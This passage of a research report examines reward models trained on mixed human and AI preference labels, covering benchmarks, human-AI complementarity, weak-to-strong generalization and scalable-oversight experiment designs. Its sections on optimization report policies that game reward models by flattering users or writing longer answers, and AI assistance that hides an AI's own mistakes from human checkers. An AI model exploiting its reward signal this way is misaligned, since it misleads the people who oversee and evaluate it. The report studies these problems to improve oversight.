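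But RewardBench 2 mostly measures whether answers are correct, on topic or safe, not which ones people like. Two language models labeled the answers to its 475 factual questions, and people only spot-checked the labels. A reward model trained on AI labels may have an advantage on those questions, because its training labels and the test labels could contain the same mistakes. The benchmark's overall score is also imprecise, because it averages six sections, some with fewer than 200 prompts. If one reward model is right and another wrong on 15% of the prompts, the difference between their overall scores has a margin of error of about 2 points.

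PPE, the benchmark by Frick and colleagues, is a better choice for human preferences. Along with its checkable tasks, it includes 16,038 Chatbot Arena comparisons labeled by 6,120 people. Its answers come from models popular in 2024, so they may not resemble what a current policy writes. Newer benchmarks cover more specialized uses. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists Long-form RewardBench, for answers that need judging as whole documents, and Personalized RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model follows individual users' criteria.

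### How well do benchmarks predict policy quality?

Benchmarks predict best-of-N results well, but not the results of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers on seven tests. Their results had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. The correlation is high partly because the two tasks are similar, and partly because the models ranged from very weak to very strong. It doesn't mean that a difference of one or two points on the benchmark is informative.

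The researchers then used 17 reward models to train the same policy. Reward models that shared the policy's base model and training prompts produced about equally good policies, even though their scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. A reward model with a different base model or different training prompts could produce a much worse policy, even if it scored high. A fair comparison of mixed and human labels therefore has to use the same base model and prompts.

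Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the language model's improvement was below 0.4 and sometimes negative. The main test used another reward model in place of human preferences, but the pattern was similar when a GPT judge compared the trained language models.

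They attribute this to accuracy counting all mistakes equally, even though some hardly affect training. A wrong score for an answer the policy almost never writes makes little difference. Underrating a mediocre answer can even help, because the policy might otherwise keep producing it and stop improving. They therefore tried a version of accuracy that ignores a wrong ranking if the bad answer still scores below the policy's average. This version usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy did, but still not well.

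### Why optimization exposes hidden differences

A fixed test set contains ordinary answers, while training pushes a policy toward the answers with the highest scores. Suppose 2% of a language model's answers have a flaw, such as flattering the user, and the reward model scores these answers above all others. Only about 4% of random pairs would contain one, so the flaw could lower accuracy by at most 4 points, and higher accuracy on other pairs could easily hide the loss. But best-of-16 sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of 16 answers, would pick a flawed one 28% of the time, and best-of-64 would do so 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning can go further by making the flawed answers more common.

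*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative reward models: the general-purpose language model Qwen3-14B and the 32-billion-parameter version of *Reward Reasoning Model*.

| Test | Qwen3-14B | Reward Reasoning Model |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| RewardBench 2, in pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| PPE human preferences | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Right choices with poor reasons, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |

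The two models were about equally accurate, and the researchers then used each one to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B, the policy's average score on tests of general chat, science, coding and instruction following also kept improving, but with Reward Reasoning Model that score collapsed.

Lai and colleagues suspect that a reward model's reasons for its choices matter, because a policy can exploit a reward model that picks the right answer because it has bullet points. In a comparison that included these and several other reward models, accuracy correlated with policy quality at only 0.22 to 0.38. The share of pairs on which the reward model both chose correctly and gave sound reasons correlated with policy quality at 0.92 to 0.96. This result is promising, but it comes from a small number of closely related reward models. The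 measure is also partly circular, since Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons and judged whether other models' reasons matched them, and its own reasons scored highest by far.

Other studies have found the same kind of problem. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), on the predecessor of the NVIDIA model mentioned earlier, reports that a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its scores by writing longer answers, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes generative reward models that did better on validation tests when they reasoned before scoring, but this advantage often reversed once policies were trained against them.

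Comparing the highest scores separately can reveal some of these differences early. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) points out that average rewards don't show disagreements among the top-scoring answers, which affect training most. It compares the full distributions of two reward models' scores on 2,000 new instructions, repeating this every 300 training steps.

### A test protocol

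A developer could run the comparison in this order:

1. Decide how the reward model will be used, and write down the measures, the margins, and the topics and groups of people that need separate tests.
2. Collect a random set of test pairs, and keep them out of training, weighting, early stopping and the judge's prompt. The people who label them should not see the AI labels or the judge's guidelines.
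3. Train the mixed-label model and the human-trained baseline on the same prompts and answers, from the same base model, with at least three seeds each. If that takes too many human labels, use public data, as in the pilot described earlier.
4. Run the non-inferiority test on accuracy. Then check calibration on a random sample of labeled pairs, and test each important topic and group against its own margin.
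5. Read the pairs on which the two models disagree, and look for consistent biases.
6. Have both models choose the best of 4, 16 and 64 answers from the policy. Where their choices differ, ask people which is better. A growing loss at larger N is a warning sign.
7. Train policies with both models and have people compare the answers without knowing which is which. Do this at several points in training, because a policy can improve at first and collapse later.

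The last step takes about 1,700 human comparisons to show that the mixed-label policy wins at least 47% of the time, if the two policies are equally good and there are no ties. At a dollar or more per comparison, that may cost less than the training runs. This policy test should not replace the earlier steps, because several of the reward models that Malik and colleagues tested produced equally good policies even though their accuracy differed widely. A test on one set of prompts could miss a weakness that would matter with another policy or a longer training run.

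## Does mixed labeling extend human oversight or only make it cheaper?

Mixed labeling makes human oversight cheaper, but there is little evidence that it extends oversight to tasks that people are bad at judging. In one fact-checking study, people and AI together were more accurate than either alone. Later studies of a wider range of tasks found almost no gain, and AI help often made people worse at catching the AI's mistakes. None of these studies trained a reward model on the combined judgments.

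### Two different claims

Suppose a company wants a reward model for answers to medical questions. Its annotators have no medical training, and 70% of the time they choose the same answer that doctors would. The company can't afford to have them label 100,000 pairs of answers, so it combines 5,000 of their labels with 95,000 AI labels.

If the resulting reward model is as good as one trained on 100,000 of the annotators' labels, the company has made oversight cheaper. It has extended oversight only if the reward model agrees with doctors more often than the one trained on the annotators' labels does. The tests in the previous section can't show this when the test labels come from the same annotators, because the reward model is marked wrong whenever it avoids one of their mistakes.

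The mixed-label model also has to beat a model trained on AI labels alone. If both agree with doctors 85% of the time, that agreement came from the judge model's labels, and the annotators' labels didn't improve it.

### Is cost the hard part?

Mallen and Belrose regard cheaper supervision as the goal of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI where human judgment is unreliable or expensive. They credit this definition to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues. One example they give is finding security vulnerabilities in complex software, where accurate labels would be extremely expensive.

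On this view, a developer can extend oversight by spending the savings on better labelers. Suppose a crowd label costs $1 and an expert label costs $50. A budget of $100,000 buys 100,000 crowd labels or 2,000 expert ones. If AI labels can make up for the smaller number of human labels, the developer gets a more accurate reward model for about the same money.

Others think the main problem is people's ability to judge AI answers, not cost. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) predicts that even experienced experts will soon be unable to judge them reliably. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) explains that some researchers at Google DeepMind prefer the term "amplified oversight" because "scalable oversight" can also mean checking a large number of answers.

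Cheaper supervision helps when correct labels are expensive but obtainable, for example if ten experts with a week each would find the right answer. Saving money on labels doesn't solve the problem if those experts would still get it wrong.

### Do people and AI make different mistakes?

A mixture of human and AI labels can be more accurate than either alone if people are right where the AI is wrong. Having fewer items to label also gives people more time for each. Labeling 100,000 pairs at three minutes each takes 5,000 hours, which is enough time for 6,000 reviews of 50 minutes each.

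*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured how much human and AI mistakes overlap. It used 3,957 questions from eight datasets, on topics such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe or a chatbot is lying. Three crowd workers answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the human one. The table compares these answers with Claude Sonnet's.

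| | People right | People wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right | 49.8% | 15.5% |
| Sonnet wrong | 12.7% | 22.0% |

People were right on 62.5% of the questions and Sonnet on 65.3%. Someone who always knew which to trust would be right on 78.0%. Adding a second AI model to Sonnet would help less than adding people, because mistakes by Sonnet and Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 for mistakes by people and a model.

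The 78.0% figure overstates what is achievable, partly because it includes lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a coin flip would correctly answer about half of the questions Sonnet got wrong. The researchers also chose datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, so AI mistakes are probably more common in these datasets than in ordinary use.

None of the tested methods for choosing between the two answers worked consistently. The tests covered 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–AI pairing. Even with the best rule for each combination, chosen after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the more accurate of the two sources alone. The confidence scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones too poorly for the methods to work. Sonnet was more confident in a random right answer than in a random wrong one only 73% of the time,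 where chance is 50%.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with GPT-5-mini. Choosing by confidence gave 69.3% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone and 49.9% for people. The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the questions. The study was too small to detect a gain of 0.4 points reliably, but its results make a large gain from these methods unlikely. On questions about deception, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

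### Where combining them worked

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues had more success with fact-checking. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini and had high-quality raters decide whether each was accurate. An AI fact-checker then searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with the most common verdict. Crowd workers took over the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower.

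| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People only, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI only | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the 280 doubtful sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's search results and quotes | 91.3% |

The method worked because the AI's confidence helped predict whether it was right. On the 280 doubtful sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences they tested it on, so the gain would probably be a little smaller on new ones.

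The last row may also exaggerate the value of AI help, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, practice had raised the accuracy of individual unassisted raters from 75.1% to 82.7%. Combining the AI with these raters gave 90.3%, and showing raters the search results and quotes no longer made a significant difference.

### When AI help makes labels better

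AI can also help people judge each answer. CriticGPT, developed by McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI, points out possible problems in code. To test it, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than other contractors did, even though these reviewers spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review.

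Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. They did not find more problems than CriticGPT did by itself, but they removed some of its false alarms.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a human had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person who could see the critique found a serious flaw 24% of the time. Without critiques, a second person gave such answers a similarly bad rating only 6% of the time. The gap doesn't reflect better judgment alone, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% covers flawless-rated answers in general. Some reviewers may also have believed false criticisms.

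McAleese and colleagues did not train a policy on the improved labels because the experiment was too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, but warned that critic models could also introduce new, consistent biases.

### When AI help hides the AI's mistakes

AI help can raise people's overall accuracy while making them less useful as a check on the AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI.

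Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help. In the first, people saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short explanation. In the second, Gemini split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about.

| | Without help | With Sonnet's suggestions | With Gemini's smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
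| Questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |
| Unsafe plans recognized | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

With Gemini's help, people's overall accuracy rose by 2 points, but they corrected far fewer of Gemini's mistakes. With Sonnet's suggestions, people could correct Sonnet on about 7% of all questions, down from 12.7%. The researchers did not treat the comparison as a controlled experiment, so differences between the groups of raters may explain part of the change.

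It seems better to show annotators evidence than an AI's conclusions. When Jain, Bridgers and colleagues showed annotators only search results and quotes, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on doubtful sentences that the AI had judged correctly. On those it had misjudged, accuracy did not change significantly (61.5% without help, 64.0% with it). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 84–86% where the AI was right but significantly lowered it where the AI was wrong.

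Dividing up a task can also hide what people are supposed to judge. In the study by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, GPT-5-mini split some conversations into questions about their surface topic, such as gardening advice, with none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. This kind of help did not improve accuracy on any of the three deception datasets. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also reports that it is difficult to help people judge an AI they know is usually right.

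### How human mistakes get into the reward model

Most ways of combining labels treat the human ones as correct, so they copy human mistakes even when the AI labels are better. Suppose one kind of medical answer is reassuring but usually wrong. Doctors prefer it in 10% of pairs, the judge model in 20% and the annotators in 60%, so the AI labels alone are off by 10 points. The statistical correction described earlier adds the 40-point difference between the judge and the annotators to the AI estimate, raising it to 60%, which is off by 50 points. More labels from the same annotators would make the estimate more precise without reducing this error.

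Learned weights have the same problem if the target set contains the annotators' mistakes, and so does a judge model given those mistakes as examples. The factor-of-two limit of Dorner and colleagues concerns only how precisely a developer can estimate the trusted labelers' judgments, not whether those judgments are right.

Mistakes that people and the AI share are harder to find. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers are the same, so a developer who looks for disagreements will miss them. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people and Sonnet were both wrong on 22.0% of the questions, compared with the 13.0% expected if their mistakes had been unrelated.

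### Can a reward model learn to be better than its labels?

A reward model may do better than the people who labeled its training data, because it starts from a language model that already knows a lot. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested a version of this idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. The small model stood in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels.

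On language tasks such as judging sentiment, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the performance gap between that model and GPT-4 trained on correct labels. Adding a loss term that favored GPT-4's own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, raised this to nearly 80%. On the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, however, the larger models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

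The method works best when the supervisor's mistakes are hard to imitate. When the gap between the models was large, the larger one often improved at first, then got worse before finishing one pass over the data because it started copying the smaller model's mistakes. Human mistakes may be easier to copy, since language models learn a lot about people from their training text. Burns and colleagues also point out that this text contains many examples of human-level work, which may make the larger model's abilities unusually easy to draw out.

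Later results on reward models are mixed. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, used models with 1 to 2 billion parameters to supervise models with 8 billion. Some of the larger models outperformed their supervisors on the original dataset but did little or no better than them on other datasets. Penalizing large changes to the pretrained model's internal representations often helped. In one case, the penalty raised the larger model's lead over its supervisor on a different helpfulness dataset from 0.6 to 4.4 points, but in another, the larger model still scored 2.6 points below its supervisor.

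The most impressive result comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic. A model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised one with 4 billion on chat preferences, mostly from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then spent five days and about $18,000 inventing and testing methods, and recovered 97%.

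However, the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see how much of the gap they had recovered. They never saw the correct labels, but they used these scores, which were computed from the labels, to choose a method. Nobody could provide such scores on a task that people can't judge.

One of the agents' methods also failed to work as well on a larger model. It estimates how likely each label is to be wrong, then combines the label with the larger model's own preference. On the small models, it recovered 78% of the gap. On helpfulness preferences with Claude Sonnet 4, it improved the score by only 0.5 points, which could be noise. Wen and colleagues found that Sonnet's own preferences, as they measured them, were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect that a better way of asking the model would help.

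A developer can also try to remove the supervisor's mistakes before training. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses the smaller model's internal activity to predict which of its labels are correct, and trains the larger model only on those. But removing doubtful labels can leave too few good examples of hard questions. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) warns that, in mathematics, this can make the larger model worse on hard questions, where people most need help.

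### What if nobody can give a trusted label?

Learning weights, correcting the judge's bias and testing the final reward model all require trusted labels. If the annotators can't judge a task, their labels don't serve any of these purposes.

Experts who can't answer a whole question may be able to rule out some answers. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's problem isn't the heart without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) combines such partial labels with a few ordinary ones to evaluate AI systems on tasks beyond any single expert.

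The idea is easiest to see with multiple-choice questions. Suppose each question has K options, and an expert rules out one wrong option, chosen at random. If an AI picks the ruled-out option with probability q, its accuracy is

$$A = 1-(K-1)\,q.$$

If experts rule out one wrong option on each four-option question, an AI that picks that option 10% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 70%. Nobody needs to know the right answers. The estimate requires nearly four times as many labels as one based on full answers, and it will be biased if experts mostly rule out the obviously wrong options.

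This doesn't help directly with preference labels, because when there are only two answers, ruling one out is the same as choosing the other. A developer would first have to split the judgment into parts, such as whether a treatment plan is safe for the heart and whether it is safe for the kidneys, and have a different expert check each.

### An experiment that would separate the two claims

To find out whether mixed labeling extends oversight, researchers need a task that experts judge well and ordinary annotators judge badly. This is a form of "sandwiching", a method that Cotra proposed in 2021, in which non-experts supervise a capable AI and experts check the result. For reward models, it could work as follows:

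1. Choose a subject such as medicine or computer security, and collect pairs of answers.
2. Have experts, non-experts and a judge model each label all the pairs. Give the experts as much time as they need, and have two of them label some of the same pairs to check that they agree.
3. Hide the expert labels. Nobody may use them to choose weights, write the judge's prompt or decide when to stop training the mixed-label model.
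4. Train four reward models from the same base model: one on non-expert labels, one on AI labels, one on a mixture of the two, and one on expert labels.
5. Test all four against expert labels on new pairs.

The table gives invented accuracies for four possible outcomes.

| Non-experts only | AI only | Mixture | Experts only | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 66% | 70% | 85% | Mixing only saved money |
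| 70% | 76% | 76% | 85% | The AI did the work |
| 70% | 76% | 72% | 85% | Human mistakes made the AI labels worse |
| 70% | 76% | 80% | 85% | Mixing extended oversight |

The mixture beats both of its sources only in the last row. By the formula in the previous section, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 2,300 test pairs if two reward models disagree on 15% of them. A second mixture, in which the non-experts see evidence gathered by an AI, would test whether this assistance improves the reward model. A third could give the non-experts more time for each label, to test whether mixing helps by giving people time to work carefully.

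It would also be useful to look separately at pairs that both the non-experts and the judge got wrong. Choosing between their labels can't produce a correct one, so if the reward model ranks these pairs correctly, it must be using what it learned elsewhere.

Several published studies contain parts of this experiment:

| Study | Who supplied the weaker labels | What they checked the result against | Trained a reward model on those labels? |
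|---|---|---|---|
| Jain, Bridgers and colleagues | Crowd workers and AI | Labels from high-quality raters | No |
| Shi and colleagues | Crowd workers and AI | Reference answers | No |
| Xu, Dahmani and colleagues | Crowd workers and AI | Reference answers | No |
| Burns and colleagues | A small model | Labels used to train ChatGPT's reward models | Yes |
| Le and colleagues | A small model | Existing preference labels | Yes |

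The fact-checking study comes close, because better raters checked what people and AI had decided together. But its raters judged single sentences, and their combined verdicts weren't used to train anything. The studies that trained reward models used small models in place of people. Skywork's comparison of annotators with and without AI tools involved both people and reward models, but Skywork tested those models on public benchmarks instead of hidden expert labels.

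Researchers could reduce the cost by starting with exam questions in medicine or law that already have reliable answers. Pairing each right answer with a convincing wrong one would give them expert labels for free, so they would pay only for the non-experts and the judge. This would test whether mixed labeling helps people recognize correct answers, but not whether it helps them judge questions such as how much risk a patient should accept.
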